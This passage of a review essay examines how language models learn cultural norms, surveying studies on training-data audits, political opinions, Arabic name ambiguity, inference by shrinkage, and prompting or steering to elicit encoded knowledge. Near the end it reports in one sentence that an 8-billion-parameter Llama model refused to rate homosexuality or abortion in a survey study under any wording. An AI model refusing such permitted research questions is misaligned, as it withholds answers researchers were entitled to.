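Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in cultural content from one training stage to the next and write that the alignment data contains less of it than the instruction data. Their table, however, shows a higher share in the alignment data (17.9%) than in the instruction data (12.1%). A breakdown by subject may explain the discrepancy. The alignment data has the lower share in seven of eleven subject areas, including the humanities, social sciences and law. But mathematics, which has little cultural content, makes up 42% of the instruction samples and only 4% of the alignment samples, which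 lowers the instruction data's overall share. The alignment dataset is also much smaller, so it contains fewer cultural samples in total. The share of cultural content clearly drops by a large amount after pretraining, but it does not decline steadily across the stages.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The labelling model read whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, so it had more chances to find something cultural in the pretraining data. People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Agreement among human annotators ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labelling model's agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi.

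A few places account for much of the cultural content. Only one South American, one African and one North American location are among the 50 most frequent in CulturaX. India ranks first, ahead of the United States, but this doesn't mean that more documents in the corpus concern India. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language. India has many written languages, each contributing 10,000 documents, while most text about the United States is in English. India also ranks first in the instruction data, where the researchers didn't equalise languages, so sampling can't fully explain its position. Another possible reason is that the labelling model named a country only when a text depended on local context, and Americans writing for one another seldom mention where they are.

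Equal sampling gives small languages more weight than they have in the full corpus, so the real distribution of places is probably even more uneven. Coverage of places also varies widely within a single language. Of the Arabic cultural samples with a known location, 19% concern Egypt and 6% Morocco. Of the Spanish ones, 32% concern Spain, although Mexico has more than twice as many people.

The findings support the view that models get little text about many places. They don't show that models lack the knowledge, because nearly two-thirds of the pretraining sample has some cultural content. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much pretraining knowledge the later stages overwrite. With little cultural content in post-training, a model could just as well keep the knowledge but seldom use it. Most of the cultural content is facts about traditions and mentions of foods, holidays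 and names, and far less is about how people should behave in a given situation. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that this is why models do better on cultural trivia than on norms. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model with the labels attached, but that experiment tests a remedy, not whether norms follow the same rule as facts.

### Do a model's opinions follow its training text?

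Political opinions resemble norms more closely than dishes do, because they concern what people should do and differ from one document to another. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection, match those in their training text.

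They sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the data behind three models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. For each issue, a language model counted the documents that support a policy (S) and those that oppose it (O). The corpus's position is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1, if all the documents oppose the policy, to 1, if all support it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, it is 0.5. To measure the models' positions, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and repeating every version 30 times.

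The correlation between the models' positions and those of their training data averaged 0.88. It was already 0.92 for OLMo 3 before post-training turned the model into an assistant, so the match does not depend on that stage. Only Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, because the model gave many invalid answers.

A correlation based on eight issues is imprecise. The results also can't show that each model follows its own corpus, because the pretraining corpora are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that each model would probably match the others' corpora almost as well. The formula ignores the amount of text, so an issue with 40 documents gets the same score as one with 40,000 if the proportions are equal. The results suggest that models adopt the more common position, but they don't show how much text a model needs to learn that a position exists. A model might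 likewise know a rare norm but follow a common one instead.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with their training text and with public opinion. They searched five corpora for documents on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. A language model rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. In a sample of 80, its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of human readers. The positions of eight models closely followed those in the corpora but showed no strong correlation with the opinions of Americans surveyed. If the same holds for norms, a model will reflect what people publish about a custom even where most members of the society think differently.

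Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of cause. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes one in which continued pretraining on Chinese state media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. On a moral topic, *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates influenced language models' predictions. Specific commitments by companies had more influence in total than scorecards rating the companies, so a text's form may matter as well as its frequency.

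*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 for phrases from the model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. This is weak evidence that models get their moral views mostly from pretraining, because pretraining contains far more text to match. A shared phrase also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

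### When more text makes things worse

The rule for facts implies that more mentions in training text should help, or at least do no harm. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found an exception in Arabic. They inserted the names of Arab and Western foods, places and people into short passages and asked models to pick out the name, such as the dish in a sentence about a grandmother's cooking. They used a large public collection of web pages to estimate how often each name appears in training text.

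Models did best on Arab names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did worse on some names with fewer than ten appearances, as the rule predicts, but also on names with more than a million. Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary words, such as makloube, a dish whose name also means "flipped". Most of the models reached nearly 90% accuracy on common Arab place names with only one meaning, but even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on names with several meanings.

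Western names rarely have a second meaning in Arabic because most are transliterations, so models can recognize them more easily than Arab names. This difference can look like a preference for Western culture. In Arabic, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identified 96% of Western places but only 81% of Arab ones. In English, where the Arab names have no second meaning either, it identified at least 99% of both.

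Text in other languages can add to the confusion. Models did worse on Arab names that are frequent in other languages written in the Arabic script, such as Persian and Urdu. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". The way models divide text into tokens also matters. A very common word usually becomes a single token, so a model starts with the same representation whether the word means a dish or "flipped". Accuracy was lowest for names stored as one token. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies store more words this way, and they did worse than models with medium-sized ones.

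These results are weaker evidence against the rule for facts than they first appear. Not all of the million appearances of the word "makloube" refer to the dish, so the dish itself may not be mentioned very often. The task also tests whether a model can recognise a name in a passage, not whether it can recall anything about the thing named. But the results show that counting words is a poor way to measure how much a model could have learned. Norms would be harder to count than dishes, because words such as "respect", "late" and "modest" are common everywhere but the behaviour they call for differs from place to place.

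### Nobody has counted the norms themselves

Researchers have mostly counted foods, clothes and names because these are easy to find. A model can connect biryani with India just by learning that the two go together, but that isn't enough to learn a norm. MEMOED would treat a statement that Indonesians open presents right away the same as a statement that they don't, since both mention Indonesians and presents.

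Larger audits of training data don't solve this problem. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign regions to 30.9 billion web documents using only their web addresses, and could do so for about a quarter of them. In a sample of their most confident labels, only 41% matched the region declared on the page. They also grouped documents from nearly 6,000 combinations of language and region into topics, and matched these to broad cultural categories. Such labels can help researchers find text about Indonesian customs, but a topic is too broad to show how many documents state the rule about presents.

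It is also unclear which language to search. *CARE* (2025) compared models on questions about Chinese culture. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 excelled on well-known people and things and on social norms, but GPT-4o and the French model Mistral Large matched or beat them on everyday common sense. *CARE* attributes this to people often leaving such knowledge unstated in their own language. Similarly, web searches in the local language found better pages than searches in English for literature and named things, but the advantage shrank or reversed for norms and common sense. An English guidebook may therefore teach a model more about a Chinese norm than a much larger amount of Chinese text that takes the norm for granted.

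No published study appears to have counted the documents that state a particular cultural norm and then tested whether a model trained on them knows that norm. Zhang and colleagues come close. They counted documents for each question, and their source covers customs, but they don't report separate results for norms. Xu and colleagues counted documents on each issue, but their issues are legal disputes within one country. Eriksson and colleagues tested everyday norms directly, and other researchers have correlated the amount of web content from each country with how closely models agree with surveys, but neither group measured how often a given norm appears in training text.

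The missing study looks feasible. Researchers could take the Cultural Atlas norms that Arif and colleagues used and search the published training data of an OLMo model for documents that state, imply or contradict each one. They would need to compare norms within the same country, because countries with more text also differ in other ways. They could then replace some of those documents and repeat part of the training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did for facts. If the model knew Indonesia's rarely stated norms as well as its often stated ones, and replacing the documents made no difference, then norms would not follow the same rule as facts, even if knowledge of Indonesian dishes did.

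## The view that models infer rare norms from common ones

A model could know Indonesia's rarely stated norms almost as well as its often stated ones because it could infer some of them from the norms of other countries. It couldn't infer a fact such as Einstein's birthday from other people's birthdays. Guides to Chinese and Thai etiquette, for example, commonly advise against opening a present in front of the giver. Someone who knew that, and nothing about Indonesia, would probably guess that the same rule applies there.

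### Birthdays, sums and norms

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from the rest of its training text, from systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic. A model that has learned addition can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together, so a rare systematic fact is not necessarily hard for a model to get right.

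*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many single mentions suggest that many other birthdays are never mentioned, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Each unmentioned birthday could be any of 365 dates, and other people's birthdays don't help narrow the choice. A model can avoid these errors only by admitting that it doesn't know.

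Many facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a poet called Dante Alighieri is more likely to have been born in Italy than in Norway. Such guesses may partly explain why OLMo 2 still answered many questions correctly after Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that linked the two halves of each fact.

Norms can be arbitrary in content and still predictable. No moral principle favours driving on the left, but a model that had learned only that Malaysians, Thais and Australians do so would correctly predict that Indonesians do too, though it would be wrong about the Philippines. Inference depends on whether a rule goes along with something else the model has learned, and customs often do, because neighbours copy one another and share religions and former rulers.

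### How much there is to infer

The survey of 90 societies in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* gives some idea of how far models could infer one society's norms from another's. Participants ranked the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation similarly everywhere, and they agreed on why somebody might object to each one. When the researchers split the societies into two halves by moral outlook, the share of people who considered a scenario vulgar correlated at 0.96 between the halves. So a model that has learned from American text that kissing in a job interview is vulgar has also learned something about how people in most of the world see it.

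Some of the differences between societies also follow a pattern. The researchers scored each society on what they call individualistic morality, meaning how far people put care, fairness and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity. One question was about what is right when somebody must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their own kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. This score accounts for 57% of the variation among 71 societies in how permissive their norms are overall. It also correlates at −0.83 with the strength of religious belief, so a model could roughly estimate a country's general permissiveness from how religious it is.

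The score also helps with particular behaviours, but only a little. Societies with more individualistic morality are relatively more tolerant of vulgar behaviour and less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour. The 57% describes one average per society, while most advice concerns something more specific. A visitor who knows that Finns are permissive still can't infer that they shouldn't wear a swimsuit in the sauna.

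### What inference costs an unusual society

Statisticians have a standard way of combining thin evidence about one case with better evidence about similar cases, which they call shrinkage because it pulls the estimate for each case towards the average. It shows what to expect from a model that learns some norms directly and infers others. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has shown that a language model carries out this calculation:

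estimate = w × own evidence + (1 − w) × average of similar societies

w = n / (n + k)

- n is the amount of relevant text about the society, here a number of passages.
- k is the amount of text at which the society's own evidence counts as much as the average. When n = k, w is 0.5.

Suppose people rate how appropriate it is to open a present in front of the giver, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Similar societies average −1.0, and k is 9. The true rating is −1.2 in a typical society and 0.6 in an unusual one, where guests like to see their presents opened. Suppose also that the passages about each society give its true rating on average.

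| Society | Passages (n) | w | True rating | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, well documented | 81 | 0.90 | −1.20 | −1.18 | 0.02 |
| Typical, poorly documented | 3 | 0.25 | −1.20 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| Unusual, well documented | 81 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Unusual, poorly documented | 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |

The estimate in the last row, for example, is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−1.0) = −0.60. A model with that estimate would advise a host to put the present aside in a society where doing so disappoints the guest.

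In every row, the error equals (1 − w) times the distance between the society's true rating and the average, so the effects of rarity and atypicality multiply. Going from 81 passages to 3 adds 0.13 points of error for the typical society but 1.04 for the unusual one. The typical society with 3 passages has about the same error as the unusual one with 81, which the rule for facts would not predict.

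Shrinkage can still be sensible, because an estimate from three passages can easily be wrong. If single passages scatter around a society's true rating with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the true ratings of similar societies scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best value of k is the ratio of the squares, 1.5² / 0.5² = 9. An estimate from three passages alone would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.87 (1.5 / √3). Shrinkage cuts this to about 0.26 for the typical society and raises it to about 1.22 for the unusual one. Very unusual societies are few, so shrinkage reduces error on average, and training rewards a model for predictions that are good on average.

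Birthdays are an extreme case of the same scheme. Different people's birthdays are spread across the year, while reliable records of one person's birthday agree, so k is close to zero and a single record is enough. Without any record, the estimate is just the average of other people's birthdays, which is worthless.

### Measuring w

Subtracting the average from both sides of the formula gives

estimate − average = w × (own evidence − average)

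So researchers can estimate w by plotting how far a model places a society from the average on each norm against how far a survey places it, then fitting a line. The slope estimates w, and would be 1 for a model that relied only on evidence about the society itself and 0 for one that gave every society the same answer.

Eriksson and colleagues calculated slopes of this kind for four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and averaged them over the societies in each of four world regions. The averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.44. Because the researchers compared each society with the average of all societies rather than of similar ones, the slopes probably overestimate w. A model that guessed Indonesian norms entirely from Malaysian ones would still place Indonesia roughly on the right side of the world average. Sampling error in the survey, by contrast, flattens the slopes.

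Two other results from the study fit the illustration. The models made societies look too alike, with less than half the spread that the survey measured. Their errors were also larger for more atypical societies, with correlations between atypicality and error of 0.41 to 0.64.

The regional pattern fits less well. If w grew with the amount of text, it should be highest in the West, which in this study includes all of Europe plus the United States, Canada and Australia. Instead, all four models had their steepest slopes in Asia (0.26 to 0.44, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 in the West). Western societies may lie closer to the world average, so that sampling error makes up more of their measured distance from it. Or text about Asian customs may be unusually informative, because so much of it is written to explain to foreigners what is different. The models also often ranked societies in the wrong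 order, which shrinkage only partly explains. Besides having little evidence about individual societies, the models must have faulty evidence or use it badly.

### Jigsaw puzzles in an elevator

Norms within a single country allow another test of inference, because nobody can have written about every behaviour in every place. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios. Some are familiar, such as kissing on a date. Others, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, are very unlikely to appear in any etiquette guide. An online sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviours are on a scale from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each scenario. The researchers then asked models to estimate the average American rating.

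The estimates of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were closer to those averages than any single participant's ratings. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, GPT-4.5 was still more accurate than 99.6% of the participants. Three later models were more accurate than between 96% and 98.7% of them. The same four researchers published *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* in 2026, which Eriksson and colleagues summarise as finding that models estimate American norms more accurately than most participants do.

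The comparison with people favors the models because participants gave their own opinions, while the models were asked to predict the average opinion. A person who hates whistling will rate it far below the average, even knowing that others don't mind it. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random error. They argue that the two tasks are similar enough to compare because people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. They may be right, but a fair comparison would ask people to predict the average too.

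The 89% doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is hard to explain by memorised statements about each scenario. A model could learn only 52 values, one for how acceptable each behaviour generally is and one for how strict each situation is, and combine them to estimate all 555 scenarios. It would make mistakes where a behaviour has a special meaning in one situation.

Some of the largest errors were of this kind. Participants rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and two of the other three models also estimated too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private distraction during a service. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low. Mumbling is usually a fault, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to talk. The models' errors correlated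 with one another at 0.29 to 0.60, as they would if the models made similar inferences from similar text.

These results come from the country that probably appears most in models' training text. They show that a model that has learned a great deal about a society can infer norms that few people there have written down. They don't show whether it can do the same for Indonesia, where it has less to start from. The researchers also did not count how often each scenario occurs in training text, so models may be accurate on some of the ordinary ones because they are mentioned often.

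### Three per cent of the words

If models answered moral questions by repeating what they had read, their answers would share many phrases with their training text. *One Model, Many Morals* checked for this overlap by using a tool called OLMoTrace to search OLMo 2's training data for exact matches with 26,382 English answers. Only about 3.1% of the words and word pieces in the answers belonged to matching passages. The share was similarly low in the other five languages tested, and nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Most matches were in the middle of the model's reasoning rather than in its verdict. The researchers conclude that the model draws general patterns from varied text instead of reproducing particular passages.

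The figure is too low for recitation to be the usual source of the answers. Right answers also contained no more copied text than wrong ones, so copying doesn't explain why they were right.

The 3.1% overlap doesn't show that the model inferred the norms, because a model can remember what a passage states and put it in new words. If it writes that the author of the *Divine Comedy* was a native of Florence, the sentence may match no document word for word, but the model can only have learned the fact from documents. To interpret the 3.1%, one would need the same measurement for factual answers. If answers about rare facts also overlapped by about 3%, the figure would not be evidence of anything special about morality. Most of the 26,382 answers also came from general tests of moral judgment written in English, which deal with common norms that a model has little need to infer from elsewhere.

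The same researchers also had a second model label the ethical theories in a Qwen model's explanations of its judgments. The explanations most often weighed consequences in five of the six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and most often appealed to duty in Hindi. The model's judgments agreed with people's much less in some languages than in others. This is what one would expect if the model applied one general way of thinking in every language, whether or not it suited the speakers. However, the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its judgments, and an expert checked the labels on only 40 of them.

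### Rules that follow from nothing

A model should not be able to infer a rule that has no connection with anything else. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested 48 such rules, which they call silly norms. Some are unexplained writing requirements, such as using more than 400 words. Others involve invented words, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". They invented or repurposed these rules so that no model could have learned from its training text that a group enforces them.

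Three AI agents, which are programs that use language models to act on their own, discuss difficult exam questions. Two of them already follow the hidden rule. The third, a newcomer running on a small Gemma model, can see how the others write, but nobody tells it there is a rule. If its message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer more questions correctly. If its message breaks the rule, they reply only "No response," which imitates how people often punish a breach of etiquette with silence instead of an explanation.

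A newcomer given only a record of the last ten discussions hardly ever followed the rule, even when the researchers used Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet. It did considerably better when they added a step in which a model compared the newcomer's draft with the group's messages and edited the draft to fit. Success still varied widely with the type of rule and the model.

The agents also couldn't tell a rule from a habit. In one group the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the members also happened to use triangles and the words "side" and "velmish". One system's description of the rule required all four. Agents that followed the real rule more often also copied more of the irrelevant habits, and kept copying them when the researchers penalised this. Children also imitate pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues point out that children do so less when the action has another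 explanation or when imitating it has a drawback for them.

The failures fit the view that models depend on inferring rare norms from familiar ones, but they are indirect evidence for it. The agents had to learn a rule from a few conversations, without any change to their parameters, whereas a model learns Indonesian customs in pretraining. The experiment therefore can't show how many documents a model needs to learn an arbitrary custom. It also has no group with a sensible rule, such as being polite to the other members. If agents learned that kind of rule from the same number of examples, the difference would show how much their existing knowledge helps.

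Models may fail partly because they don't look for a rule. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether models can infer the local norms of a group chat from earlier messages and follow them in a reply. Most models did poorly with an ordinary prompt. When the prompt told them to attend to norms, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 81.6%, though several other models improved little or got worse. The best models can evidently learn unfamiliar conventions from examples, at least when told to look for them.

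### When the common rule takes over

Shrinkage blends the rare pattern with the common one, so a little evidence still moves the estimate a little. Work on how models learn grammar suggests that a common pattern can also replace a rare one entirely. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained very small models, with 11.5 million parameters, on web text. After a prompt such as "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". In one training run, the model got 94% of such test items right early on and almost none later, even though the training text still contained sentences that support the rule. It predicted "he" instead, which is more common on the web. It still completed "Tom cried because" correctly, so it could still use a pronoun but had lost the rule for matching it to the name.

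Whether the rule survived depended on how often the training text supported it. The same small model kept the rule in all nine runs on a collection of simple stories in which girls' names and "she" often occur together. When the researchers edited the stories so that the pronoun contradicted the name every time, the rule disappeared. Accuracy on a second rule, the use of "an" before a vowel, fell step by step from 96% to zero as they replaced more of the correct examples with wrong ones. However, adding supporting sentences to the web text, at up to three times the rate found in the stories, did not reliably bring the pronoun rule back.

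A model might learn the Indonesian norm about presents at some point in pretraining and then lose it to the more common pattern in English stories, as happened with "she". The amount of contradicting text would then matter as well as the amount of supporting text, and neither n nor k accounts for the contradicting text.

But the effect depends heavily on model size. In Pythia, a family of public models, the collapse was deepest in the smallest model and had vanished at 410 million parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, so they have room for both the common pattern and many exceptions. A custom may be much rarer than a girl's name followed by "she", so the same collapse could conceivably happen to it in a larger model, but nobody has tested this for norms.

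### Inference or stereotype?

People usually call it stereotyping to treat Indonesians as if they were Thais. Someone who did this might often be right about gift-giving and still not know much about Indonesia. This objection matters in practice because users can't tell from a model's answer whether it comes from knowledge or from a guess about the region.

Ordinary tests also hide the difference. Suppose there are ten poorly documented societies, nine like the typical one in the table and one like the unusual one. The estimates for opening a present fall on the correct side of zero for nine of the ten, with an average error of only about a quarter of a point. The model would score 90% on a benchmark with two options per question. But it would give everyone in the tenth society the opposite of good advice, and no one could tell from the score that it had hardly any evidence about the other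 nine.

Inference also depends on which societies a model treats as similar, which it learns from text that outsiders may have written. An outsider's category such as "Asian" can group people whose customs differ. OLMo-7B may have made this kind of error when it associated kimonos with South Korea.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. According to the study, using models to gauge world opinion could reinforce stereotypes. If people outside the West express stronger moral concerns, shrinkage would produce this pattern by pulling the estimates for both groups towards the middle. If they express weaker ones, the models exaggerate a real difference, which is closer to what people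 usually mean by a stereotype.

The defence of inference is that ignoring similar societies would usually be worse. With three passages to go on, the error for the typical society in the illustration is about three times as large if the model disregards what it has learned about similar places. People who move abroad reason in the same way, and most of them manage. Their guesses are tolerable because they know they are guessing, watch how others react and ask when unsure. A model could do something similar by telling the host in Jakarta that people in the region usually set presents aside, but that it is less certain about Indonesia. It would need to measure how much of its answer comes from evidence about Indonesia, which is what w represents.

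The objection is right that inference can't replace knowledge. A model can't get a society's norms right by analogy where they differ from its neighbours' norms, so its accuracy on them should rise with the amount of text that states them, as it does for birthdays. The society's own text should matter much less for norms that its neighbours share. For example, removing every document about Indonesian gift-giving from the training data might not change a model's accuracy on those norms, as long as the Thai and Chinese documents remained.

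## The view that models know more norms than they show

A model may give a host in Jakarta American advice but still describe the Indonesian custom correctly when asked about it. On the third view, most failures on rare norms occur when a model has encoded the norm but doesn't use it. Pretraining text covers nearly every society, so a large model has probably encoded far more customs than its everyday answers reflect. It fails because it doesn't retrieve the norm, doesn't connect it with the request, or learned in post-training to answer differently. If so, the number of pretraining documents about a norm would explain little about the advice users get.

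The case for this view starts from the finding that leading models fail to recall facts more often than they fail to encode them. Jang and colleagues showed that recall takes practice, and post-training data contains so little about culture that models may get little practice at using the norms they have encoded.

### Green pumpkins

Japanese learners of English often say that pumpkins are green, because most pumpkins in Japan are. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

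They measured this difference with two-option questions, such as which of two first names, one American and one local, is more likely "here". For example, they compared accuracy on English questions that began "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on the same questions in Turkish without that sentence. Across four languages and seven models, naming the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The largest gain was 68 points, for a small model called Aya on Bengali. Larger models gained less. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 gained 35 points, and the 27-billion version gained 22.

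Putting one local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, before the question removed much of the difference. The word "lira" doesn't indicate which first names are common in Turkey, so the model must have learned that already.

The measure is flawed, though, because it changes both the language and whether the prompt names the country, so a model's poor Bengali widens the gap. A question about names "here" is also ambiguous, since somebody writing in French may live in Senegal. Without cultural context, GPT-4o declined to answer 32% of the name questions and 64% of the city questions, which is arguably sensible. First names are also easier than norms, because a model only has to associate a name with a place. Still, the effect extends to norms, since the models in Arif and colleagues' test also gave more fitting advice when the prompt named the country.

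Veselovsky and colleagues also got local answers without naming a country. They recorded Gemma's internal activity on contrasting versions of the same questions, such as with and without cultural context, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v, which they added to the model's activity, h, while it answered new questions:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets how strongly the vector steers the model. A vector computed from questions about names also worked for cities, and a vector computed in one language worked in others. The vector therefore seems to carry a general instruction to answer for the user's own society. The details about Turkey or Bangladesh must come from elsewhere in the model, which is good evidence that the model had already encoded them.

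In longer answers, naming the country made stories more alike and, according to a model acting as judge, more stereotyped. Steering largely avoided this.

### Naming a country

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of naming a country in the prompt, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later extended it to models from 2024. They asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and respect for authority. Researchers use the same ten questions to place countries on a map of values with two axes, one running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values.

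Each model first answered as "an average human being", then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The error is the straight-line distance on the map between the model's answers and the country's survey results.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Reduction | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
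| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

By default, the models answered much like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming Jordan in the prompt cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordanian values from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could evidently estimate those values but didn't do so by default. But naming the country increased the distance for Finland (from 0.20 to 2.43), Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48) and Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94), even though the default answers already fitted Taiwan poorly.

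GPT-4o ended up much further from Finland than from Jordan. A default that already fits Finland can hardly improve, but that doesn't explain the gap. The rule for facts doesn't explain it either, unless Jordan is better documented than Finland. GPT-4o may have exaggerated whatever it associates with Finns. The overall improvement is also smaller than the third view requires, since even with the newer models, naming the country removed well under half of the average distance.

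Tao and colleagues asked everything in English. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté varied the language too. They collected 332,640 answers from ten models to 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey, covering 11 countries and their languages. For each question or dimension, they calculated the correlation across countries between the models' answers and people's. These are the averages:

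| Prompt | Hofstede | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answer as a person of that nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, answer as a person of that nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the nationality helped much more than switching language, and worked best in English. This ranking of prompts was the same for both surveys and held for nearly every model. It supports the idea that models need a cue to use what they have encoded. Yet a correlation of 0.44 would account for only about a fifth of the differences between countries. On the importance of politics, the correlation was negative with every prompt.

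The models also varied their answers too little between nationalities on some moral questions. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation of the country averages, divided by their mean, was 0.59 for people and 0.29 for models answering in English as named nationalities. For abortion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.18. At other times, the models exaggerated national stereotypes. When Google's Gemini answered as a Dutch person, it described an ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Meta's Llama began several Russian answers with "Comrade".

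### Weak language or missing knowledge?

Models may do worse in a local language because they handle the language badly, even if they have encoded a lot about the culture. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of poor language ability from that of missing cultural knowledge. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions concerned a particular country's culture, while others required no local knowledge. The researchers estimated each model's ability on a scale where each additional unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

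On the general questions, models did better in English in every case, by 0.79 units on average. In Telugu and Nepali, the study's lowest-resource languages, the English advantage was 1.22 units on general questions but only 0.27 on cultural ones. The difference of 0.95 estimates how much the local language helps a model recall local knowledge, apart from how well the model handles the language. The same estimate was 0.77 for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French together, and it did not clearly rise or fall with a language's resources.

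Translation may inflate these estimates. The general questions came from an English test and were translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions came from local sources and were translated into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it exaggerates the English advantage on general questions and understates it on cultural ones, though native speakers did remove poor translations of the cultural questions. The estimates also compare languages, not countries, so they don't show that models know as much about Nepal as about France. The questions mostly test cultural facts rather than norms.

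### How much the wording matters

A prompt can change a model's answers for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the part of Tao and colleagues' test that names no country. They found the same Western default, but a friendly or combative tone in the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the map, though one small model moved by only 0.11. The largest shift is nearly three times GPT-4o's average improvement when the prompt named a country.

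They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

- σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated.
- σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings.
- σ_culture is the standard deviation of the average answers of different models.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This is a harsh test, because adding the two standard deviations overstates their joint effect and because models that share a Western default differ little from one another. A high ratio means that the question doesn't reliably distinguish between models, but a model may still distinguish Jordanians from Finns.

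Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and 107 countries, so random noise is unlikely to explain their overall improvement. However, their wordings all had the same neutral tone, and the result for any single country is less reliable. Some models refused to answer, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that would not rate homosexuality or abortion under any version of the prompt. Its refusals don't show what it had encoded about people's views on either.

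### Moral distinctions before post-training

If post-training hides norms, they must already be present in the base model, which has only been pretrained. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for moral distinctions inside seven base models and the instruction-trained version of each. It used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

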